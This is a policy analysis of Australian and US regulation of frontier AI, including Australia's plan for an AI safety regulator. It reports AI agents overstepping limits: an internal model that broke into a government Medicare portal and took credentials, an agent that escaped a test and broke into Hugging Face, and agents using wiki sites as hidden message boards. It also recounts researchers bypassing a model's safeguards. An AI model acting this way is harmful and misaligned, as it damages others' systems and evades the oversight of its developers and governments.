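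Most of the large assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, had started to introduce age checks or filters. This may mean the codes are working on frontier companies, but OpenAI was also introducing age checks in other countries, so the change cannot be attributed to Australia alone.

A clearer example of a foreign AI provider complying with an Australian regulator involved a British company whose "nudify" services made fake nude images of real people. AEI's *Australian regulator takes aim at chatbots* (2025) notes that the commissioner took enforcement action in September 2025. The company cut off Australian users that November.

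Before a company faces the maximum fine under the codes, the regulator normally has to find a breach, direct the company to comply, and, if the company disobeys, ask a court for a penalty.

The Digital Duty of Care will replace the codes. Parliament passed it on 25 November 2026, and its main duty takes effect in a year, according to Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). The law covers AI chatbots as well as social media. Goel (2026), in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*, reports that companies will have to give the regulator a risk assessment every year and notify it before making significant changes that could create new risks. Users will be able to sue companies that breach the duty. Officials will be able to investigate with fake accounts, so they could pose as a 13-year-old and see what a chatbot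 tells them without asking its maker for access.

The maximum fine will be 5% of worldwide turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater. Based on 2025 revenue, that would be about US$20 billion for Alphabet and US$655 million for OpenAI. The percentage is higher than the 3% in the EU's rules on general-purpose models but lower than the 6% in its Digital Services Act. Supporters of the sector-by-sector approach can fairly cite this law, because Parliament greatly increased an existing regulator's penalties without creating a new AI agency.

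But the duty concerns harms such as child sexual exploitation, threats of violence and the promotion of terrorism or self-harm. Mallesons' *Digital Duty of Care* points out that the draft also required companies to assess all reasonably foreseeable risks, and that it was unclear how far this requirement went. Even on a broad reading, the regulator would have to stretch an online safety law a long way to stop a company from selling a model that is good at breaking into hospital networks.

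#### Consumer law

The ACCC can take a company to court for misleading customers, whatever technology is involved. In October 2025 it sued Microsoft, alleging that the company had misled about 2.7 million Australian subscribers when it added its Copilot AI assistant to their software and raised the price. According to the ACCC, Microsoft did not tell them they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot.

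Australian consumer law can apply to American companies that have no office in Australia, as a case against Valve, which runs the Steam online video game store, settled. Valve argued that the law did not apply to its refund terms. In 2016 the Federal Court found that Valve had both dealt with consumers in Australia and carried on business there, where it had about 2.2 million accounts and owned servers. The court fined Valve A$3 million, and its appeals failed. A frontier AI company that sells subscriptions to Australians would have difficulty arguing that its ties to the country are weaker than Valve's.

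Consumer law could also help with safety claims. If a developer advertises that it has tested a model thoroughly, the ACCC can investigate whether that is true and use its compulsory powers to demand documents. It may have trouble enforcing a demand for documents held in California, and it has much less to investigate if a developer makes no such claim.

The law also lets a minister ban or recall dangerous consumer goods, and its definition of goods includes software. It is doubtful that this power covers a chatbot running on a remote server, because it looks more like a service. A model that businesses use through an API is even less like a consumer product.

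#### Privacy and medicines

The Privacy Act governs how companies collect and use personal information, including to train models. The OAIC can investigate, order a company to stop a practice or delete data, and ask a court to enforce the order or impose a penalty. Its 2024 guidance warns developers that personal data is not lawful to train on just because it is public. From 10 December 2026, organisations that use computers to make decisions that significantly affect people must explain this in their privacy policies, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026). Like the rest of the Act, this rule is about personal information, but a model trained without any Australian's data could still help someone attack a hospital.

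The TGA comes closest to the control that exists for aircraft or drugs. A company cannot normally supply a medical device in Australia until the TGA has entered it in a register, and the TGA can later cancel the registration. Software that diagnoses disease can count as a device. Since 2023 the TGA has told developers who put language models into such devices to show where their training and test text came from and whether it suits Australian patients. A foreign manufacturer needs a local sponsor, so the TGA has someone in Australia to deal with.

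Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends on the purpose for which the company supplies it. One sold as a diagnostic tool is a medical device, but a general assistant usually isn't, even if it runs on the same model and millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

### Clearview AI and X Corp

Two long disputes with American companies tested whether Australian regulators could make their powers effective abroad.

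Clearview AI, based in New York, copied billions of photographs from websites to build a face-recognition service for police. In 2021 the OAIC found that the company had collected Australians' biometric information without consent, and ordered it to stop and to delete the images within 90 days. Clearview argued that it did no business in Australia. It had given trial accounts to some Australian police forces but had ended them in 2020.

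In May 2023 a tribunal rejected that argument. It held that Clearview still carried on business in Australia because its software repeatedly copied images from servers there and those images were essential to the product. Frontier companies also gather training data by copying websites around the world, so on the tribunal's reasoning a developer might fall under Australian privacy law without having any Australian customers. By then Parliament had made the test easier to meet by removing a requirement that the company collect or hold the information in Australia.

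Clearview appealed and then withdrew, so the order stood. In August 2024, the privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, said the OAIC would take no further action. She questioned whether Clearview deserved more of the office's resources when it already faced regulators in several countries and a class action in the United States. The OAIC did not report that Clearview had deleted the images. The regulator had won on the law, but a company with no office, staff or obvious assets in Australia could hold out until a small regulator stopped pursuing it.

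X Corp, Elon Musk's social media company, could less easily ignore Australia because it had many users there. In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a live-streamed service in Sydney, and the eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove 65 posts showing the attack. X hid them from Australian users but left them up elsewhere. The commissioner argued that this was not enough because Australians could still see them by using virtual private networks.

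The Federal Court briefly ordered X to hide the posts worldwide, but in May 2024 Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend the order. The Act required a company to take all reasonable steps to remove material, but he did not think Parliament meant this to let an Australian official decide what people in other countries could see. He also expected foreign courts to ignore such an order. The commissioner dropped the case a few weeks later.

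The ruling suggests that an Australian regulator can expect changes to how a frontier model is offered in Australia but should not count on changes elsewhere. Changes within Australia would be enough to protect Australian children from a chatbot, but they would not protect Australian hospitals from attackers using the model overseas. The decision depended on the wording of one provision and came at an early stage of the litigation. Parliament could write a broader provision, though foreign courts might still refuse to enforce it.

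The commissioner did better in a dispute over information. In February 2023 she required Twitter, now X, to report what it was doing about child sexual abuse material. Twitter merged into X Corp the next month, and X Corp argued that the notice to Twitter did not bind it. The Federal Court rejected this argument in October 2024, as did three appeal judges in July 2025, according to eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice*. X Corp then admitted that its report had not met the notice's requirements, according to the Federal Court's penalty judgment.

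The court ordered X to pay a penalty of A$650,000 and A$100,000 towards the regulator's costs, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Federal Court makes Elon Musk's X pay $750k*. The regulator had originally fined X A$610,500, so the court's penalty was only slightly higher. The courts confirmed that an American company has to answer an Australian regulator's questions, but the judgment came more than three years after the notice, and a frontier developer releases several generations of models in that time.

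### What the AI Safety Institute adds

The sector regulators have few people who can test a frontier model, and the Australian AISI is meant to help them. Charlton gave it the goals of analysing and testing new AI models and applications, supporting regulators and agencies as they respond to AI risks, and shaping safe development and international governance in Australia's interests. He said it was testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. It is also working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, on the risks of many AI agents interacting, and with CSIRO, the national science agency, on how people can oversee very capable systems.

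In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with the UK and Canadian institutes. Charlton said these gave the Australian AISI access to shared testing methods, expertise and intelligence on the risks of advanced systems. That access could save the Australian institute years of work, but the British institute also depends on companies' consent and may not be free to share everything it learns from them.

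Charlton said that the Australian AISI "works closely with regulators without being a regulator itself", and the government had told the Senate the same in April. This arrangement works if the institute finds a problem that a regulator can act on. If it found that a chatbot gave children instructions for self-harm, the eSafety Commissioner could take over. If it found that a model could guide a novice through an attack on a hospital, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, could warn hospitals to prepare, but none of the four regulators clearly has the power to order the developer to fix the model.

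### Where the existing laws stop

In the hospital case, Australia could complete parts of the five steps. Critical infrastructure law already requires large hospitals to report a serious cyberattack within 12 hours, so the government would soon know about the attack, but it might not know that an AI model had carried it out, because the developer has no general duty to report it. OpenAI did not tell the government about its agent's June breach of a health department website until September.

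Regulators would find it harder to get access or require a change. No existing Australian law requires a frontier developer to routinely hand over its safety tests, admit independent evaluators, or change a general-purpose model before release because it has dangerous capabilities. The exceptions are narrow. The TGA can demand evidence about a medical device before sale, online safety standards require risk assessments for certain illegal content, and the ACCC can demand documents when it suspects a breach of consumer law.

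Defenders of the sector approach could reply that harm happens where people use AI, so regulators should focus on the hospitals, banks and apps that use it. Australia also has few ways to change how American companies train models. *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, from the research centre ADM+S, criticises the plan but agrees that the country has limited regulatory influence because it is not a major AI producer. A rule that applied before release might lead companies to launch late in Australia, or not at all.

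The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had already answered the first point in the government's 2024 paper. It observed that many existing laws place duties on businesses that use AI, but that these businesses may lack the information or resources to judge how developers trained and tested a model. When a business uses a model through an API, the developer keeps control of it. An Australian clinic could therefore be liable for a fault that it could not see or fix. The department also warned that many laws deal with harm only after it has occurred, which is a serious weakness when a model can reach the whole country on the day of its release.

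The second point is stronger, but most frontier companies already write safety reports and run tests for the European market, so giving Australia copies would take them little extra work. They would be much more likely to leave if Australia demanded a separate version of the model.

The government gradually gave up this view. In July 2026 Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said that it had been "only natural" to respond sector by sector until then, and promised national AI standards in law, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*. In November he announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. The government expects to introduce the legislation in early 2027. Until Parliament passes it, sector regulators have to use their existing powers to deal with frontier AI companies.

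## The view that Australia needs a regulator for frontier AI

Supporters of a dedicated regulator argue that Australian law covers the people and businesses that use AI but mostly leaves out the companies that build it. Their best evidence is an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website and the government did not find out for almost three months. Albanese promised national AI standards in July, before he knew about the break-in, and their scope changed after he found out. The early plans dealt mainly with data centres and with companies that train models in Australia, but the break-in showed that a company could do damage there with a model it had not yet sold to anyone.

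### The Medicare incident

On 18 June, OpenAI's research team asked an internal model, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public products, to look into public spending on medicines. After repeated refusals, the model broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics and took files that were not meant for the public. Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that Services Australia, which runs the portal and the Medicare health insurance scheme, also found that the model had written files to a server.

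The portal held totals for Medicare and subsidised medicines and was separate from the systems that process patients' claims, according to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the government has found any sign that the agent reached medical records or other personal information.

OpenAI's account of what else the agent took has changed. In its first email to Services Australia, the company wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials (passwords or keys that open other systems). Eighteen days later it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. OpenAI also acknowledged activity on three other Australian government websites but said its agents had reached no sensitive records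 there.

Most of the dates below come from emails the government tabled in parliament in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in, after searching billions of past test and training runs |
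| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the fault and alert the national cyber security centre |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AISI learn of the incident |
| 22 September | OpenAI and Services Australia hold their first technical call |
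| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover what its agent had done. It then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and the government took another nine days to tell its own prime minister. A legal reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days, and a regulator with a staffed reporting line could have shortened the nine. Neither would have helped with the first eight weeks, because a company cannot report something it has not noticed. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, who was most worried that one of the richest AI laboratories had failed to notice its own agent attacking someone else's system.

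In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. It promised support for the affected agencies, money for cyber defence from a US$1 billion global fund, and an Australian task force to draw up recommendations. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry.

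### Whether OpenAI broke the law

Sources disagree on whether the breach broke any Australian law. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, described this as unclear, while HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the breach broke none. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not started an investigation, according to Information Age. That explains why nobody has charged OpenAI but doesn't settle whether anyone could have. The government was the victim and could have made a report itself.

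The main obstacle to prosecution is probably intent. Under Australia's Criminal Code, a person commits an offence if they intentionally access restricted data, knowing that they have no permission. A company can commit the same offence, but prosecutors generally have to show that its directors or senior managers authorised or permitted the conduct, or that its culture encouraged or tolerated it. OpenAI's researchers had asked for spending figures, and nothing published so far suggests that they wanted a break-in. The AI agent made the decision, and a court cannot convict an agent. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

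The regulators that were together supposed to cover AI also had little basis for acting. The agent took no personal information, so the privacy commissioner had no obvious case. OpenAI had not misled a customer or sold a medical device, and the agent had not shown anyone harmful material. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, had predicted this kind of gap in December 2025. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, she compares regulating AI agents under general laws to regulating drones with road rules.

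### What the European Commission heard

The European Commission seems to have been better informed about similar events that summer. In July, an OpenAI agent that had got out of a test broke into Hugging Face. There were also hacking incidents involving Anthropic's models. According to the Commission, the companies reported these incidents to it before they became public, and it later questioned them. The reports could have come a month or an hour before, so the comparison with the Australian government's 84-day wait is loose.

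The obvious explanation is that European law requires companies to report and Australian law does not. The reporting duty in Article 55 of the AI Act took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone until a year later, after the Hugging Face break-in. At the time of the break-in, companies did not yet risk a fine, though they knew the Commission would gain that power.

The Act's definition of a serious incident is also narrow. It covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A break-in at a statistics portal would probably not qualify, and the Act largely exempts testing before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the broader Code of Practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.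 If those terms had applied to reports to Australia, OpenAI would have had to report by about 17 August, more than three weeks earlier than it did.

Circumstances also explain some of the difference. Hugging Face is a technology company that could notice an intrusion and talk about it, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it quiet, whereas Services Australia noticed nothing. European rules did not make every incident public. OpenAI discussed its agents' use of wiki sites as message boards only after reporters had revealed that a swarm of the agents had taken over a German site, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company then conceded that such incidents called for more openness.

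The legal duty probably accounts for part of the Commission's advantage, mostly by giving companies a known office to report to and a reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI had contacts in Canberra, but nothing obliged it to use them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, about a week before the email. The Commission heard early but took little visible action. In Soares, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology firms, complains that Europe responded to the Hugging Face break-in with silence.

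### The rapid review

On 24 September Albanese set up a taskforce, led by his department, to review how the government handles cyber incidents caused by AI. On 10 November he published and accepted all 18 of its recommendations but withheld the report, suggesting that national security was the reason.

Three of the recommendations concern developers directly, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes them from the official list. Recommendation 3 is to consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of incidents such as misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Recommendation 4 is to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. Recommendation 8 is to consider changing the criminal law, either by making the worst breaches of regulation crimes or by creating a "failure to prevent"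 offence. Accepting a recommendation to consider an offence does not commit the government to creating one.

The failure-to-prevent offence would apply to a company whose model caused harm, if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is liable when someone acting for it bribes a foreign official, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors do not have to show that the directors knew. A similar offence for AI would remove the problem of proving intent, and the argument in court would be about the company's precautions. OpenAI would have had to explain why a model without the usual safeguards could reach government websites and why nobody was watching it.

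Judges would then need to know roughly what a careful AI laboratory does, and the laboratories currently know far more about that than anyone else. The review also left open whether the company or the prosecution would bear the burden of proof on this point.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, thinks the people in charge of AI companies should face criminal liability, because the companies are too rich for fines to matter. A failure-to-prevent offence would not by itself meet his objection, because it would apply to the company, and courts punish companies mainly by fining them.

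### The duties announced on 10 November

The government announced its plan for a regulator on the same day. Charlton had explained the thinking behind it in an October speech, arguing for regulating the process by which a company finds and manages risks instead of listing the risks in law. The Medicare incident supports him to some extent. A legislator listing risks in 2025 would have included biological weapons and perhaps attacks on power stations, but probably not a model breaking into a website in its persistence to look up medicine spending. But a company can follow its own procedure faithfully and still make a bad decision, and the regulator then has to show that the procedure was inadequate.

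Ministers proposed six duties for frontier AI companies. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Piper Alderman, discusses each one.

1. Companies would have to maintain security controls at all stages of development and deployment. This duty bears most directly on the June break-in, because the model was still internal. Here it would go further than the EU's AI Act.

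2. They would have to identify and manage serious risks from their models. The ministers did not define "serious". Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare incident minor, so the duty might not cover a similar case unless the law also counts what the behaviour could have led to.

3. They would have to allow independent evaluation. The Australian AISI would do the testing, and the regulator could penalise a company that refused. The ministers did not specify whether testers would see a model before release or a version without safeguards, both of which the Commission can now request.

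4. They would have to notify the government of incidents rapidly. Burke said that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, so a deadline of several weeks would be of little use to a defender.

5. They would have to maintain and publish safety and security frameworks, the documents in which a company describes how it handles dangerous capabilities. This is the duty closest to Charlton's argument. The ministers did not explain whether the regulator could reject a weak one.

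6. They would have to respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes. This would let Australia tighten its requirements without a new Act each time. Companies will want to know who writes the updates and how much notice they will get.

All six match recommendations that parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence sent Albanese on 12 October. The committee has its own plan for who should carry out the evaluations.

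In the hospital case, the plan would fill the largest gaps left by existing regulators. The developer would have to report what its model had done, and outsiders could test the model. But the ministers described only penalties for companies that break their duties, and did not mention powers to order a change to a model, delay a release or end a service, which the Commission has under Article 93. If an Australian test showed a model could guide a novice through an attack on a hospital, and its developer had carried out all six duties, the regulator might have nothing to penalise.

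### Which companies the law would cover

The protections would apply to every frontier company that wishes to "operate in Australia", according to the ministers' statement in iTnews. The government's earlier proposal, in a consultation that closed on 9 October, was much narrower. It tied incident reporting to companies that train advanced models inside Australia, according to IBTimes Australia's *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). A company that trained its models only in the United States would not have had to report incidents.

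The ministers have not defined "operate". Existing Australian laws contain several tests that could be used, such as having users or carrying on business in Australia, and these can lead to different results. OpenAI would meet any of them because it sells ChatGPT subscriptions to Australians. A developer that reaches Australians only through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud might argue that the cloud company is the one operating there.

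It is less clear whether the duties would cover a model still being tested. If they apply to companies, OpenAI's business in Australia would make it accountable for its internal models too, including the one that entered the portal. If they apply to individual models, as the EU's mostly do, OpenAI could argue that the model was not operating commercially in Australia. The ministers referred to companies, which favours the broader reading, but the bill's drafters could still choose either.

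The plan does not define "frontier AI" precisely. The government describes it as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability. Piper Alderman lists computing power, capability and revenue as possible tests. A revenue test would be simple to apply but would miss a new laboratory with a powerful model and few customers. Using the EU's computing threshold would save companies a second calculation. Whichever test is used, a model slightly behind the frontier can still break into a poorly defended website.

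The size of the penalties is also unknown. Ministers have promised only that the penalties will be "significant", and have not decided whether directors could be personally liable.

### The state of the bill

Reports of the timetable differ partly because they refer to different stages. HeadTopics gives the end of 2026 for the national AI standards. Information Age reports that the government expects to announce further details of the standards by then and introduce them to parliament in 2027. Information Age's account fits the other evidence better. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that ministers were still writing the legislation in November, and on 1 December Information Age still expected the legislation in 2027. The parliamentary committee's full report was due on 30 November, which leaves little time to use it in any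 announcement this year.

The government has given no date for the duties to begin. Parliament allowed a year between passing the Digital Duty of Care and starting its main duty. If it passed the AI bill in mid-2027 and allowed the same interval, companies would not have to comply until mid-2028. Even on a faster schedule, Australia would have no compulsory reporting rule for some of the most capable models yet released.

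Some of the government's response does not need a new law. The Department of Home Affairs has ordered agencies to list, by March, any systems whose configuration an AI agent might exploit. Services Australia has since taken the Medicare portal, which was an old system, offline. This work protects the government against AI agents regardless of what their makers do, including agents from companies that the new law would never cover.

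### Objections and replies

The Australian Computer Society, the professional body for technology workers, does not oppose a regulator but doubts that the plan provides for the people a regulator would need. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked where those people were in the plan and how anyone would know they could do the job. The society wants the law to set capability requirements for people who test high-risk models or investigate serious incidents. This is the most practical of the criticisms, and the government has not fully answered it. The Australian AISI can borrow methods from its British and Canadian partners, but its annual budget of A$7.5 million is less than the pay of a few senior researchers at a frontier company.

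Industry's main worry is investment. When Albanese announced the wider standards in July, Belinda Dennett of Data Centres Australia told Information Age that whether the new laws attracted or deterred investment would depend on the detail. Albanese shares some of this concern and has said that trying to legislate for every risk could mean Australia loses the investment altogether. He also wants companies to train models in Australia, partly because the government believes this would give it more influence over them. A strict law could therefore reduce the influence the government hopes to gain.

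Supporters can answer that the six duties would mostly require large developers to do what they already do for Europe. OpenAI is in an especially weak position to object, since Altman called for strong global standards at the UN Security Council the day before Albanese revealed the break-in. But companies that support global standards may still resist a separate Australian one, and dozens of national rules with different definitions and deadlines would be a burden. Australia could reduce the problem by copying the EU's definitions and accepting reports written for the EU.

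Another objection is that a company expecting a fine or a criminal charge has a reason to avoid looking closely at what its agents have done, or to describe it vaguely. The review's answer is "limited use" protection, which restricts how regulators can use what a company discloses voluntarily. Australia already offers something similar to victims of cyberattacks. Piper Alderman points out that the ministers did not mention this protection when they announced the duties, though they had accepted the recommendation to explore it. The protection suits near misses that nobody has to report. It would be harder to justify for incidents that a company must report anyway, because the company could make a serious failure difficult to punish by disclosing it on time.

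Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School had praised the 2025 plan because it began by looking for gaps in existing law, and the Medicare incident exposed such a gap. Defenders of the sector-by-sector approach might say that one break-in at a statistics website is weak evidence for a new agency, but The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate has since named the unintended actions of AI agents as a new threat. Parliament might have filled the gap with a smaller reform, by adding a reporting duty to existing cyber security law and giving the Australian AISI a legal right to test models. That would be quicker than creating a regulator, but someone would still have to decide whether a company's precautions were good enough, and no existing regulator has that job.

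Any version of the law would be hardest to apply to a company that chooses not to do business in Australia. The six duties would not apply to it, but its agents could still reach Australian websites from a test in another country. Australia's computer crime laws cover acts abroad that have results in Australia, so a failure-to-prevent offence drafted in the same way could apply. To collect evidence or enforce a sentence, though, Australian police would need help from the authorities where the company was based, which for most frontier developers is the United States.

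## The view that the real limits are set in Washington and by the companies

Some analysts think dependence on the United States goes much further than police work. They argue that the US government and the companies decide who may use the best models and when, so other governments should concentrate on getting good terms. Merchant makes the strongest case for this view as it applies to Australia, in an August 2026 report about access rather than regulation. The best evidence for it came in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two new models.

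### Managed dependence

Merchant calls Australia's reliance on American AI structural, meaning that no Australian policy could end it soon enough to matter. Merchant rules out Chinese models for security work and the most valuable commercial uses. Building frontier models at home would cost too much, and even Australian-owned data centres would need American-designed chips.

Merchant therefore proposes "managed dependence", in which Australia would negotiate terms rather than accept whatever the market and its alliance with Washington produce. It would seek the same models that American users have, without extra restrictions, and a dependable American supply of computing inside Australia for sensitive uses such as government work.

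Equal access matters because a slightly older model can be good enough for a task and still lose to a better one. If attackers use the best available model to look for weaknesses in a hospital's network, the hospital's defenders need a model that can find the same weaknesses first.

Merchant would negotiate in three layers, starting with an agreement between governments. In October 2025 Australia and the United States committed to developing a Technology Prosperity Deal, a type of cooperation agreement the United States already has with Britain, Japan and South Korea. Merchant wants it to exempt Australia from export controls on frontier models. AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, is a precedent. Under it, Washington accepted Australia's export controls as comparable to its own and allowed defence trade without licences. Merchant also wants the deal kept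 apart from trade disputes, because Washington was able to suspend its British agreement over unrelated trade issues.

The second layer is a set of agreements with the AI companies. Australia has one with Anthropic, which covers safety work, economic data and forecasts of infrastructure needs. Merchant would add quick access to new models, versions that run on classified government systems, and protection for ordinary Australian customers against late releases and higher prices.

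The third layer is the cloud companies. Australia controls the land, planning approvals and grid connections that they need for data centres, and could ask for commitments on capacity, continuity and price in return.

A promise of access lasts only while the United States would lose something by breaking it. Merchant therefore looks for assets that American AI depends on, that engineers cannot design out of the supply chain, and that few other countries can provide. Australia would not threaten to withhold them, because a threat from a close ally would destroy the trust that makes them valuable. Merchant calls this "cooperative leverage" and identifies three possible sources.

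One is processed minerals. China produces about 98% of the world's gallium, which chipmakers use. Merchant projects that a plant at Wagerup in Western Australia will provide 32% of the gallium mined and refined entirely outside China by 2028–29, and that a second plant at Pinjarra would raise the share to 55%. Both projections assume every announced plant opens on time and runs at full capacity.

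Another is computing. American cloud companies have disclosed plans to invest about US$16.5 billion in Australia, compared with US$36.2 billion in India, so Australia has no special position as a place to run models. Merchant thinks it could gain one by hosting the training of frontier models, which requires a lot of electricity and a host country that Washington trusts.

The last is testing models for national security risks. Australia could do this at a classified level because it belongs to Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

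Merchant concedes that none of these gives Australia the leverage it needs today. The mineral projections are for 2028 to 2030 and a training centre would take years to build, whereas the US government cut off access to Anthropic's models in a single evening.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an order on AI and security, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, whom developers and officials would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

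A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, for defending computer systems. The US government had already seen a preview, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses.

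At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

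The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company would have to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the software flaws were minor and that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write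 the same code.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* reports another explanation for the order, which some people trace to Anthropic's sharing of a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. If they are right, Washington was deciding which foreign customers an American company could have.

On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the Commerce Department removed the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing with the government when other American and foreign partners could get access to Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

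Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block Amazon's technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to models, technical staff to help with testing, and quick reports of serious ways around its safeguards.

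On the evidence so far, this is the clearest case of a government setting a limit on a frontier company. Anthropic objected publicly but complied within hours. In under three weeks, Washington learned of a possible danger, stopped the service and obtained a change to the safeguards. It is less certain that Washington judged the risk correctly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the department's testing centre, CAISI, assesses such risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

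### The legal basis

Export controls are rules on what companies may send abroad. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a named company that it needs a licence. The Commerce Department had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes a ban covering all foreign nationals as unprecedented.

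The letter cited two provisions, according to a commentary by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

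Lawyers found several things new in the order. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, but the letter also covered Australians, Germans and everyone else without American citizenship or residence rights. The order also applied to the model itself, whereas earlier AI controls had covered chips and, briefly, model weights.

The largest question is whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. The "deemed export" rule treats a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as having sent it to that person's country. An engineer who can copy the model's weights plainly receives the technology, but a customer receives only answers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote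 access, which suggests its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

The government could argue that some of a model's outputs are controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. It could also argue that a foreign laboratory can extract much of what a model can do by putting huge numbers of questions to it and training its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the second argument, because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer could work backwards from it to the code.

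Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, while the Harvard essay called it "novel and uncertain". No court has ruled on the question. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

It is still an open question whether the United States has the legal standing to give other countries less access than its own citizens, so Merchant goes too far in thinking the episode proves that it does. But the uncertainty would be of little practical help to a foreign government. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing, and if it had sued, a newer model would probably have replaced the one in dispute before a judge ruled.

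### Voluntary review after June

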